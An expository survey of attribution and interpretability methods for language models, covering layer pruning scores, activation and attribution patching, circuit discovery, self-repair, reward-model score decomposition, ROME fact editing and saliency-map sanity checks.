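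Scores that take more computation don't necessarily beat the cosine score. With each benchmark's own training set, ranking layers by the rise in perplexity after removal gave an average of 54.9, and ranking them by the change in the model's output distribution, as *FinerCut* does, gave 57.4. Both methods actually remove the layers, so their weakness must be in what they measure afterwards. A gradient score that summed the absolute value of each weight times its gradient gave 52.4. This calculation differs from the one for layers A and B above.

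Accuracy-based ranking took an average of 4.6 hours on one graphics processor, while the cosine score took about 9 minutes. Using accuracy-based ranking to remove half the layers of Llama-3-70B would take an estimated 1.1 to 8.5 days on two faster processors. That would hinder a researcher who wants to compare many models, but it is a short wait for a company that will run the pruned model for months.

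A harder problem is that each measurement covers the removal of only one layer. When Hinostroza and colleagues ranked Mistral's layers once on the mathematics set and removed the lowest eight together, accuracy fell to 0.22. Recomputing the ranking after each removal, as researchers do with attention heads, gave a different set of layers and an accuracy of 0.44. Layer 17 seemed moderately important at first but became highly important after some later layers were removed. Recomputing may still miss the best set because the procedure never restores a removed layer. It made almost no difference for the cosine score.

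Healing narrows the gap between the rankings, at least when few layers are removed. Hinostroza and colleagues rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 100. After removing 25% of the layers and retraining briefly on each task, accuracy-based ranking averaged 60.5 and the cosine score 59.6. They describe random removal as competitive at 25% removal, but on MMLU it reached only 34.6% accuracy, compared with 61.6% for accuracy-based ranking and 58.8% for the cosine score. With half of the layers removed, the averages after healing were 42.2 for accuracy-based ranking, 31.2 for the cosine score and 20.5 for random removal.

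## Finding the components behind one behaviour in a language model

Researchers who want to explain or change one behaviour need a ranking for that behaviour alone, because ranking layers by lost accuracy doesn't show how a model does any particular thing. They usually compare two nearly identical prompts that call for different answers, then look for the components responsible for the difference.

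A common test sentence is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied this task in GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads. They measured success by the logit difference:

F = logit of "Mary" − logit of "John"

The difference between the right name's logit and the wrong name's averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences of this kind, and the model gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. The difference is more useful than the logit of "Mary" alone, because anything that makes both names more likely cancels out.

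### Activation patching

Activation patching compares this clean prompt with a corrupted one, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the answer is "John". To score one head, a researcher takes four steps:

1. Run the clean prompt and record F.
2. Run the corrupted prompt and store the head's output.
3. Run the clean prompt again, but replace the head's output with the stored one and let all later components recompute.
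4. Record F again. The change is the head's effect.

HydraHead's importance score is this effect as a fraction of the difference in F between the two prompts.

The two prompts differ in only one word, so the patch leaves most of what the head was doing intact. Setting its output to zero would also remove information unrelated to the choice of name. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, so they replaced outputs with averages over sentences that mention three unrelated names. These averages keep the grammar but remove the clue to the answer.

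Patching in the other direction, from the clean run into the corrupted one, tests whether a single head is enough to bring "Mary" back.

Wang and colleagues also used path patching, a refinement that changes a head's output only along chosen routes to later components. This let them work backwards from the output to find 26 heads that together do most of the task. Some detect that "John" appears twice, and others use this to make a third group, the name movers, attend less to "John". The name movers then copy the remaining name to the output. These heads form a circuit, a set of connected components that carries out a behaviour.

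The three name mover heads put 59% of their attention on the correct name on average. The more attention they paid to a name, the more they raised its logit, with a correlation above 0.81. But two other heads with similar attention patterns lowered the logit of the name they attended to, so an attention map alone would not have distinguished them from the name movers.

### Estimating every patch at once

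Patching all n heads takes n + 2 forward passes for each pair of prompts, or 146 for GPT-2 small. Circuits also include the connections between components, called edges. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges, counting each head's queries, keys and values separately.

Attribution patching estimates all these effects from one gradient. Let h be a component's output on the clean prompt and h′ its output on the corrupted prompt. Like gradient times activation, the method assumes that the gradient of F stays the same all the way, but the path ends at h′ instead of zero:

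effect ≈ (h′ − h) · ∂F/∂h

Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the same idea to edges, using the gradient at the input of the receiving component. *Beyond Patching* (2026) explains that the estimate is too small where F is locally flat at the clean prompt, even if the edge is important.

EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov introduced in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), averages the gradient over several blends of the two prompts. If z and z′ are the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, the version for components is

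effect ≈ (h′ − h) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂F/∂h, with the gradient taken at z′ + (k/m)(z − z′) for k = 0, …, m − 1

Relevance patching (RelP), introduced in *RelP*, keeps a single backward pass but replaces the gradient with a coefficient ρ from layer-wise relevance propagation:

effect ≈ (h′ − h) · ρ

To compute ρ, the backward pass treats each nonlinear step as multiplication by a fixed number, namely the step's output divided by its input.

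A function with a ceiling, such as F = min(2h, 1), shows how the estimates differ. Suppose that h = 1 on the clean prompt and changes at a constant rate as the clean prompt is blended into the corrupted one. The table gives the effect of patching in each of two corrupted values of h.

| Method | h′ = 0 | h′ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching (exact) | −1 | 0 |
| Attribution patching | 0 | 0 |
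| EAP-IG with m = 5 | −1.2 | 0 |
| RelP | −1 | −0.4 |

Attribution patching misses the first effect because the gradient at h = 1 is zero. EAP-IG averages the gradient over five points. The gradient is 2 at three of them, so the average is 1.2 and the estimate is slightly too large. RelP treats the function as a straight line from zero to the clean value. Its estimate is correct when the corrupted value is zero, but it shows a false effect when the corrupted value is still above the ceiling.

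The costs for one pair of prompts are as follows, assuming a straightforward implementation.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching, n components | n + 2 | 0 |
| Attribution patching | 2 | 1 |
| EAP-IG, m steps | m + 2 | m |
| RelP | 2 | 1 |

With m = 5, EAP-IG takes several times as long as attribution patching, but its running time doesn't grow with the number of components. All four methods need a corrupted prompt that lines up with the clean one word for word. Such a prompt is easy to write for the Mary and John sentences but hard to write for an open-ended request.

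### How close the estimates come

*RelP* compares both single-gradient methods with exact activation patching on 100 pairs of indirect-object prompts. These are the Pearson correlations for four of its eight models:

| Model | Attention: attribution patching | Attention: RelP | MLP: attribution patching | MLP: RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.979 | 0.962 | 0.195 | 0.992 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.461 | 0.965 | 0.006 | 0.956 |
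| Gemma-2-2B | 0.942 | 0.956 | 0.910 | 0.952 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.395 | 0.569 | 0.471 | 0.622 |

RelP's advantage over attribution patching is largest for MLP blocks. For attention outputs, attribution patching scored above 0.87 in six of the eight models, so a researcher who only wants to rank heads may gain little from switching to RelP. On attention outputs, both methods did worst in Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, which raises the question of whether they fail on large models generally.

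A study of a much larger model suggests that size alone isn't the problem. In *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B abstract patterns to complete, such as AAABAAA (the answer is B), with words in place of the letters. They computed the exact patching effect and the attribution-patching estimate for each of the model's 5,120 heads. The two scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.983. Their top-20 lists shared 19 heads, and their top-150 lists overlapped by 91%.

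The Spearman correlation over all heads was only 0.60. The Pearson correlation can be higher because a few heads with large effects dominate it, while the Spearman correlation counts every head equally. If most heads have effects close to zero, tiny errors can scramble their order. Attribution patching therefore looks reliable here for finding the most important heads, but less so for deciding which unimportant heads to prune first. Pinier and colleagues make a similar point, and warn that a check on one model doesn't establish the same accuracy on others.

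Attribution patching was then used to rank the heads of other models. Across 17 models, removing the top 12.5% of heads lowered accuracy by 42.6 percentage points more than removing the same number at random. The rankings therefore identified heads the models needed for this task.

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that scores components without a corrupted prompt. The method starts with the direction in the residual stream that raises the logit of the target word, and carries it backwards through the layers using simplified linear versions of the attention and feed-forward steps. This gives each component an "effective target", and the component's score is the dot product of its output with that target. The calculation takes one forward and one backward pass.

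Jantsch and colleagues compared these scores with exact patching for all 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the indirect-object task. The results resemble those for the 70B model, with a Pearson correlation of 0.80 and 14 heads in common among the top 20. The Spearman correlation was 0.905 among the heads with real effects but only 0.39 over all heads, about 900 of which had negligible effects. On long passages from a reading test, the method took 129 seconds, while activation patching took 5,371 seconds.

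The method scores contributions to one word's logit, so it can miss heads that work by lowering the logits of competing words. It also counts contributions that would raise the logit of any name, not just "Mary". Comparing against a corrupted prompt filters out much of this, which is a reason to write one where possible.

### Backup heads and self-repair

Exact patching also has a problem, because the rest of the model may react to the change. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers from GPT-2 small at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, although they had expected the task to fail. Other heads had taken over the copying, and the researchers called the eight with the largest direct influence "backup name movers". In the intact model, four of these eight closely resembled name movers, while the others behaved differently. For example, one seemed to track and copy the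 subjects of clauses.

When a component has a backup, removing that component alone understates its contribution. Suppose head A adds 3 to the logit difference, and head B adds nothing while A is present but 2.8 when A is removed. Removing A therefore lowers the logit difference by only 0.2. A third head that adds 0.3 and has no backup would rank above A, although it contributes a tenth as much.

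Wang and colleagues suspected that this was caused by dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training and so favours models with backup parts. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023) found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. When they replaced the output of attention layer 18 on a factual prompt, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer and partly made up for the loss.

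McGrath and colleagues measured each layer's direct contribution, which is the amount its output adds to the logit through the model's last linear map. They compared this with how far the logit fell when they ablated the layer. Ablating a layer should lower the logit by at least the layer's direct contribution, since it can also disrupt later layers. For most prompts and layers the logit fell by less than that, and the two measures correlated poorly except in the late layers.

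Some late MLP blocks were another cause, besides the backup layers. These blocks lower the logit of the word the model ranks as most likely. When an earlier attention layer was removed, they lowered it less, which offset part of that layer's lost contribution.

Part of the compensation may come from rescaling, without any component responding. The model rescales the final residual stream to a standard size before computing logits. If a large component disappears, the stream gets shorter, so the rescaling enlarges everything that remains.

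Rushing and Nanda's *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports self-repair in several families of models but describes it as imperfect and noisy, so multiplying every removal effect by the same factor can't correct for it. Holding later heads fixed during the test, as HydraHead's designers did, prevents those heads from compensating, but the result no longer measures what the model would lose in practice.

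Attribution patching may partly avoid this problem. Its gradient measures how later components respond to a very small change, and a backup head that takes over only when another head fails may not respond to such a change. The estimate could then be closer than exact patching to the other head's original contribution, even though the difference would count as an error if the estimate were judged by its correlation with exact patching.

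Self-repair also makes it hard to know when a circuit is complete, because a circuit can match the model's performance without including every head involved. When Wang and colleagues kept their 26 heads and replaced the outputs of all other heads with averages, the model retained 87% of its original logit difference. A smaller circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that lower the right name's logit, came even closer, with a logit difference within 0.1 of the full model's.

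They tested completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model. If the circuit contains everything the model uses, their performance should fall by similar amounts. This held for randomly chosen sets of heads, but a search for the worst case found sets whose removal left a gap of up to 3.09 between the two, which is 87% of the full logit difference. Even this unusually careful analysis had left out parts of the model that could affect the task.

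### Circuits for six tasks

A circuit for one task should contain mostly the same components from one example to the next, and it should matter more for that task than for others. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, call these properties consistency and specificity. They tested both in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, using six tasks: two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, the indirect-object task, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions.

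For each task, the researchers used EAP-IG and RelP to score every attention head and MLP block on 1,000 examples. They kept the top 10% for each example and defined the task's circuit as the components kept in at least half of the examples. They then repeated this for individual neurons inside the MLP blocks.

EAP-IG and RelP often ranked the same components differently, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.36 between their scores on the same example. Noise among unimportant components could explain a low correlation, as in the comparisons with exact patching, but the two methods also selected different circuits. Their circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard index of only 0.23. The EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56, so the choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did.

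Some of the disagreement may come from how Li and Subramani set up the methods. They evaluated RelP at the corrupted prompt, while EAP-IG averaged over points from the corrupted prompt to four-fifths of the way to the clean one. They also correlated EAP-IG's scores with the absolute values of RelP's, which would lower the correlation if EAP-IG's scores kept their signs. Determining which method is more accurate would require exact patching on the same examples.

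To test whether a circuit matters, Li and Subramani set its components to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples. Removing almost any large group of components does damage, so they also removed a random group of the same size, with the same mix of heads and MLP blocks, from outside the circuit. Their score is

necessity = (accuracy without the random group − accuracy without the circuit) / full accuracy

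If the full model scores 80%, removing the random group leaves 60% and removing the circuit leaves 20%, the necessity is 0.5.

Pinier and colleagues' experiments show why this comparison is needed. They removed 800 heads from Llama-3.1-70B that attended to the odd one out in a pattern, such as the B in AAABAAA. Accuracy fell from 71.5% to 63.5%, which might suggest that these heads were moderately important. But removing 800 random heads typically lowered accuracy to below 50%, so the selected heads mattered less than average. (Their random groups matched the number of heads but not the layers they came from, which may account for some of the gap.)

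Li and Subramani measured specificity as the drop in a task's accuracy when its own circuit is removed, minus the average drop when each of the other five tasks' circuits is removed. The table also gives reuse, the typical share of one example's top 10% that belongs to the task's circuit.

| Measurement | EAP-IG, heads and MLP blocks | RelP, heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG, neurons | RelP, neurons |
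|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse (median) | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Necessity (mean) | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Specificity gap (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks were consistent but barely specific to their task. Removing a task's own EAP-IG circuit lowered performance on that task by only 0.7 points more than removing another task's circuit. Circuits of neurons were much more specific, but only about 4% of the neurons selected for a typical example belonged to the shared circuit. Replacing outputs with averages instead of zeros gave similar results. The gaps were 1.6 and 6.9 points for heads and MLP blocks, and 36.1 and 30.7 points for neurons.

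### When a circuit contains most of the MLP blocks

The high overlap between EAP-IG circuits for different tasks looks less surprising once we count the components. Gemma-2-2B has 208 heads and 26 MLP blocks, so the top 10% is about 24 components. Li and Subramani count about 24 MLP blocks and no heads in its EAP-IG circuit for addition. If the circuit for another task also contains 24 of the 26 blocks, the two circuits must share at least 22, which gives a Jaccard index of at least 0.85. They report averages of 0.83 and 0.88 for the two Gemma models.

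A model without nearly all of its MLP blocks is unlikely to do any task. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small still did well on the indirect-object task when they removed any one MLP block except the first, but couldn't do it when they removed all the later blocks at once. If two circuits both contain most of the blocks, removing either circuit will make the model fail at both tasks, so the specificity gap will be close to zero whatever the attention heads do.

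This also undermines the size-matched control. The random group has to come from outside the circuit, but the addition circuit leaves out only about two MLP blocks, and none in Llama-3.2-3B, where it contains all 28. The control therefore can't have the same mix of heads and MLP blocks as these circuits, and some of the average necessity of 0.56 probably reflects the number of MLP blocks removed. RelP's circuits for the Gemma models had a much smaller share of MLP blocks, and their necessity was only 0.11 and 0.08, compared with 0.47 and 0.63 for EAP-IG. A fairer test would rank heads and MLP blocks separately. The neuron circuits don't have this problem because they contain only about 1% of the neurons in Gemma-2-2B.

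Li and Subramani have other evidence that these circuits aren't specific to their tasks. They built stricter circuits, using only components that appeared in every example's top 10%, and removed just the components that one task's circuit had and another's lacked. For most tasks, this hurt other tasks at least as much as the task itself. Addition was the exception, losing 95% of its accuracy while the others lost 25%. These results are stronger evidence than the 0.7-point gap because removing fewer components is less likely to break the whole model.

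They also looked at the 17 components that all six circuits shared in Llama-3.2-3B. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads, one of which was an attention sink. Components may be shared because every task needs them, which can be checked by testing them on unrelated tasks. Researchers have sometimes read such overlap instead as a sign that two tasks use the same algorithm. For example, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 medium shared 78% of its heads with the circuit for a task about coloured objects.

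### Smaller components

Neurons seem a better choice for changing one behaviour without affecting others, but a list based on scores averaged over many examples can miss neurons that matter to the behaviour. Removing the shared neurons of the indirect-object circuit left accuracy on that task unchanged.

Li and Subramani studied this in Gemma-2-2B using features instead of neurons. Features are directions in the residual stream learned by a separate network called a sparse autoencoder, and only a few are active at a time. Removing the 256 features shared by most indirect-object examples left accuracy at 100%. But removing each example's own top 10% of features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20, dividing its probability by at least 160,000.

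They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary between examples. This is plausible, because different sentences contain different names. But each example's own top 10% contains about 1,100 to 3,100 features, several times as many as the shared set contains, so a size-matched control would be useful here too.

Single features can be quite specific in vision-language models. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) removed features associated with spatial relations such as "above" or "left of", one at a time. Accuracy on matching spatial questions fell by 6% to 31%, while accuracy on general questions about images changed by at most 1.5%. The published lists contain the features whose removal caused the largest drops, and the researchers built each feature's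 test from the examples that activated it most. Both choices favour large effects, so a typical feature would probably have a smaller effect, but they don't explain why general accuracy hardly changed.

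## Whether a high rank shows where to intervene: reward models and fact editing

Removing a feature is the simplest way to act on a ranking, but people often want to change what a model does, such as making it state a corrected fact or stop rewarding flattery. They usually start with the top-ranked components. This assumes, first, that the output depends on the components that contribute most to it and, second, that a component the output depends on is a good place to make a change. Work on reward models tests the first assumption, and work on editing facts tests the second.

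### Splitting a reward into one term per component

A reward model is a language model that scores answers instead of writing them. Developers train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, so that the better answer gets the higher score, and then use its scores to train a chatbot. If the reward model gives high scores for the wrong qualities, the chatbot learns to write answers with those qualities.

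The score r depends on the residual stream at the last token of the answer:

r = w · h_final + b

Here h_final is the stream's final vector, w is a fixed vector of trained weights and b is a constant. Like a logit, the score splits into one term per component:

r = w · h_embed + Σ_l (w · attn_l + w · mlp_l) + b

where h_embed is the original token vector, and attn_l and mlp_l are the outputs of the two sublayers in layer l. The split is exact if every term gets the same rescaling that the model applies to the whole stream before scoring. An ordinary language model has a separate sum like this for each possible next token, while a reward model has only one.

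*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) applied this split to two open 32-layer reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM. In Skywork, the last MLP was among the ten largest contributors for 199 of 200 pairs of answers that differed in helpfulness. Across both models, the last MLP was in the top ten for at least 192 of 200 pairs in every test of helpfulness, safety and correctness.

Nadaf then used activation patching on all 64 sublayers, replacing each one's output on the better answer with its output on the worse answer. The Spearman correlation between the size of a sublayer's contribution and the size of its patching effect averaged −0.256 on Skywork and −0.027 on ArmoRM. The table shows the top three sublayers under each measure for one helpfulness pair on Skywork, in units of reward.

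| Rank | By direct contribution | By patching effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Last MLP (5.60) | First MLP (30.31) |
| 2 | Second-to-last MLP (1.90) | Second MLP (11.53) |
| 3 | Third-to-last MLP (0.91) | First attention sublayer (6.09) |

On a correctness pair, patching favoured attention sublayers near the middle of the network.

### How an exact sum can mislead

As with logits, each term measures only a component's direct effect on the output. Suppose component A writes the number 1 into a part of the stream where w is zero. Component B reads this number and adds 5 to the score. Component C also reads it, but adds 4 only if B has added nothing.

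| Component | Direct contribution | Drop in score if removed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 |
| B | 5 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

The contributions sum to the correct score of 5. A contributes nothing directly, but it is the only component necessary for the score, because B and C both depend on it. Removing B has little effect on the score because C compensates, as in self-repair. In a real model, rescaling can add to this compensation.

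These effects are real, but they probably don't explain all of Nadaf's result. Nadaf attributes the near-zero patching effects of the late MLPs to parallel paths that compensate for them. Compensation can't explain the last MLP's near-zero effect, because only the rescaling comes after it. That MLP may have contributed about the same amount to both answers, so swapping its outputs changed little. Or the patch may have missed the token that matters. When two answers differ in length, the library copies outputs only over the length they share, so if the better answer is longer, its last token keeps its original output.

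The large effects of the early sublayers are also suspect. Patching the first MLP changed the score by 30.31, but the two answers in a helpfulness pair differ in score by only 6.4 on average. The two answers contain different words, so the patch combines the first MLP's output for one word with the token vector of another. This probably disrupts the model much more than changing one name in the Mary and John sentences.

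The evidence is also limited because each correlation comes from a single pair of answers, as Nadaf acknowledges. A full patching run took about 30 minutes per pair, compared with 10 seconds for the contributions. ArmoRM combines 19 scores in proportions that depend on the prompt, but Nadaf used the plain average of the 19 directions, so the split is only approximate for that model. The results are a good reason not to treat direct contributions as causal effects, but tests on two models with one author's library are not enough to show that the two rankings generally run in opposite directions.

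### When contributions and interventions agree

Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, found much better agreement in Pythia-410M, a small language model with 384 attention heads. Each prompt contained a mixture of 200 Bs and Cs, then 50 As, then a request to choose the word "various" or "successful", neither of which was correct. They measured how much the gap between the two words' logits changed when the number of Bs rose from 50 to 150, and called this change the count effect.

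A head's direct contribution to the count effect is the change in v · d, where v is the head's output at the last position and d is the direction that raises one word's logit relative to the other's. Li and colleagues drew 500 sets of heads for each of four ways of ordering the symbols, and added up the contributions in each set. These sums had a Pearson correlation of 0.84 to 0.92 with the effect of ablating the set, and 0.76 to 0.88 with the effect of patching in outputs from the other count.

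Several features of the experiment make the contributions more likely to agree with the effects of intervening. The researchers intervened only at the last position, where they also measured the contributions, whereas Nadaf compared contributions at the last token with patches throughout the text. The researchers' prompts also lined up symbol by symbol, and they scored only attention heads. If the sets varied in size, that would also raise the correlations, because larger sets tend to have larger sums and larger effects.

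They also prove when the measures must agree. The effect of an intervention is the summed contribution plus a remainder, which covers the rescaling and everything that later components do in response. If the remainder is never larger than ε, ablation and patching both give results within ε of the summed contribution. The result nearly restates its condition, and high correlations don't establish that ε is small, but it does show why weak effects are harder to locate. A remainder of 0.1 is 3% of the count effect when the symbols are in random order (3.184), but 42% when all the Bs come first (0.239).

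Li and colleagues then chose sets of heads in three ways. The first method took the heads with the largest direct contributions, and the second took those with the largest effects when patched one at a time. The third added heads one by one and tested the whole set after each addition. They gave each set up to one point for how much of the count effect disappeared when they ablated the set, and up to one point for how closely patching the set reproduced the effect.

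| Order of the symbols | Heads chosen | Direct contribution | Single-head patching | Joint search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bs first | 1 | 1.880 | 1.865 | 1.880 |
| Cs first | 12 | 1.352 | 1.285 | 1.414 |
| Alternating | 3 | 1.765 | 1.695 | 1.830 |
| Random | 7 | 1.611 | 1.520 | 1.689 |

Direct contributions did slightly better than single-head patching for all four orders, although patching is an actual intervention. The patching ranking used patches in only one direction, from the high count to the low one, which may have put it at a disadvantage. The joint search did best or tied, but it had optimised the same score that the test used. Its advantage came entirely from reproducing the count effect, since ablating the heads with the largest contributions removed slightly more of that effect than ablating the heads from the joint search.

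### Causal tracing and the ROME edit

Even a component with a large causal effect may not be the best one to change. The main evidence comes from attempts to edit single facts in language models.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, began by looking for where a model recalls a fact. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching that uses random noise to corrupt the prompt:

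1. Run a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and store the hidden states.
2. Add noise to the token vectors of "The Space Needle", so that the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. Run the noisy prompt again, but restore one stored state, at one layer and one token.
4. Measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" comes back.

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token brought back up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the end of its name.

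They tested this with an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats the second weight matrix W of an MLP as a memory that turns a key, representing the subject, into a value, representing what the model has learned about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME takes the MLP's internal activation for "Space Needle" as the key k, averaged over several contexts. It then searches for an output vector v that makes the model answer "Paris", and changes the matrix to

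W_new = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Multiplying W_new by k gives exactly v. The matrix C records which keys are common in ordinary text, and the edit uses it to change the outputs for those keys less, so that other facts stay intact. If C were the identity matrix, any key at right angles to k would give the same output as before.

In a test with 2,000 false statements, ROME made GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, prefer the new answer in 99.9% of cases, and in 99.1% when the researchers reworded the prompt. For similar subjects, whose answers should have stayed the same, GPT-J preferred the true answer 78.9% of the time, down from 83.0% before editing.

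Meng and colleagues also tried ROME at different layers of GPT-2 XL. On average, edits at around layer 18 carried over best to reworded prompts. Tracing had found its largest effects close to that layer, and they took this as confirmation that the facts were stored there. But they had also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well. If so, tracing a fact to one of these layers wouldn't make that layer a better place to edit it than the others.

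### Does tracing predict where edits work?

Two measures can peak in the same region on average and still disagree about every single fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, therefore compared them fact by fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J already completed correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at each layer, restoring five neighbouring MLPs at a time. They then applied ROME at nine different layers and scored each edit by

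rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the new, false answer. An edit that raises it from 0.02 to 0.95 scores 0.93/0.98, or about 0.95.

At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, and it was close to zero in most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%. Tracing placed many of the facts outside layers 4 to 9, for example in layers 16 to 20, but edits within layers 4 to 9 still changed them.

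These numbers look more dramatic than they are because ROME's success rate is so high. Its average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so tracing had little variation to explain. Hase and colleagues addressed this well by repeating the analysis with other editing methods and goals. The methods were ROME, a variant called MEMIT that spreads the change over several layers, and ordinary training restricted to one layer or five. For a prompt whose right answer is "Spain", the goals were:

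| Editing problem | Goal |
|---|---|
| Error injection | Make a false answer, such as "Sweden", more likely |
| Tracing reversal | Make the model give the answer it gave when the subject was noisy |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less likely |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more likely |
| Fact forcing | Make the model answer "Spain" even though the subject is noisy |

Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, so much of it remained unexplained. Adding the tracing results explained at most 3.2 percentage points more. Tracing helped most with fact forcing, which copies the set-up of causal tracing and has little practical use. Even for fact forcing, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the tracing results. The main finding also held in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, and when the researchers located facts by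 setting representations to zero.

Hase and colleagues suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Each layer adds to a shared stream, so a strong enough change at one layer can override what other layers add before or after it. An edit can therefore work at a layer other than the one where tracing finds the original information. Hase and colleagues still credit tracing with showing that the last token of the subject's name matters, and ROME works better there than at other tokens. To choose a layer, an engineer would do better to try the edit at each layer on a sample of facts and keep the layer with the best average result.

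### Edits that work in the wrong place

If edits can succeed in layers that don't store the fact, a successful edit is poor evidence that the edited layer stores it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) gives a mathematical explanation for why such edits can work. A rank-one edit like ROME's has nearly the same effect as changing the MLP's activations along a single direction. That direction can combine a component that normally doesn't affect the output with one that normally doesn't vary with the fact, and changing both together activates a pathway the model wasn't using. In the paper's experiments on facts, changes along such directions strongly raised the probability of a false answer, but the effect disappeared when the researchers replaced the whole MLP activation instead. The paper therefore argues that working rank-one edits should exist in many MLP layers, whether or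 not those layers recall the fact.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a similar problem with editing attention heads to make a model more truthful. They started from an earlier method that trains a probe on each of a model's 1,024 heads to distinguish true answers from false ones, selects the 16 heads with the most accurate probes, and adds a fixed vector to their outputs. Editing the selected heads this way made the model's answers more truthful and informative than editing 16 random heads did, and the difference was highly significant.

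Wang and Veitch then replaced the fixed vector with an edit they trained to be as effective as possible at the selected heads. These heads now did about as well as training the output matrices of all the heads, but random sets of 16 heads often did just as well. The result is therefore not good evidence that truthfulness is located in the selected heads. Their original advantage had come largely from the crude fixed-vector edit, which used the same activation statistics as the probes that selected the heads.

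Using fewer heads didn't restore the advantage of choosing them by probe accuracy. Wang and Veitch trained an edit at each of 24 randomly chosen single heads, and five of them matched the result of training all the heads, though none of the five had an accurate probe. If this sample is typical, about a fifth of the model's heads would do as well. The other 19 heads did worse, so the choice of head still matters.

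## Tests of the attribution methods themselves

Results for one score on one network, like those on reward models and fact editing, may not hold for other scores or networks. Researchers have also designed tests that apply to any attribution method. Most of the older tests check scores for inputs, such as pixels or words, and the newer ones check scores for components.

### Scrambling the weights

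An attribution score should reflect what a network has learned, so destroying that learning should change the score. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into two tests of saliency maps, the heatmaps that score the pixels of an image. In the first test, they replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back towards the input, and compared the maps before and after. In the second, they compared the maps of a network trained on correct labels with those of a network trained on shuffled labels.

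Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, the heatmap method in TensorShield, passed. Guided Backprop, a version of the gradient that drops negative values on the way back through the network, failed. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backprop map by the Grad-CAM map. The maps from these two methods hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that doesn't use a neural network.

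Gradient times input and integrated gradients had mixed results. With random weights in several blocks of layers, a person could still make out the bird in the picture, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score still resembled the original. But when the scores kept their signs, the rank correlation fell to zero almost at once. This happens because the input is one of the two factors multiplied to get each score. Suppose four pixels have values of 0, 0, 5 and 8. Random gradients of 0.3, −0.9, −0.4 and 0.6 give scores of 0, 0, −2 and 4.8, while gradients of 0.7, 0.2, 0.5 and −0.5 give 0, 0, 2.5 and −4. The signs flip, but the ranking by absolute value stays the same.

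The same could happen with components, since gradient times activation has the same form and researchers usually take absolute values. A head with a very large output may rank high almost regardless of its gradient. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) found that layer-wise relevance propagation also kept the outline of a bird after several blocks of random weights.

Later work questioned the check. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the images. Guided Backprop passed when each image held several objects and only one of them determined the label. An image with a single object is a poor test because almost any map outlines that object. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that, on images, every method that leaves the gradient calculation unmodified responded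 to random weights.

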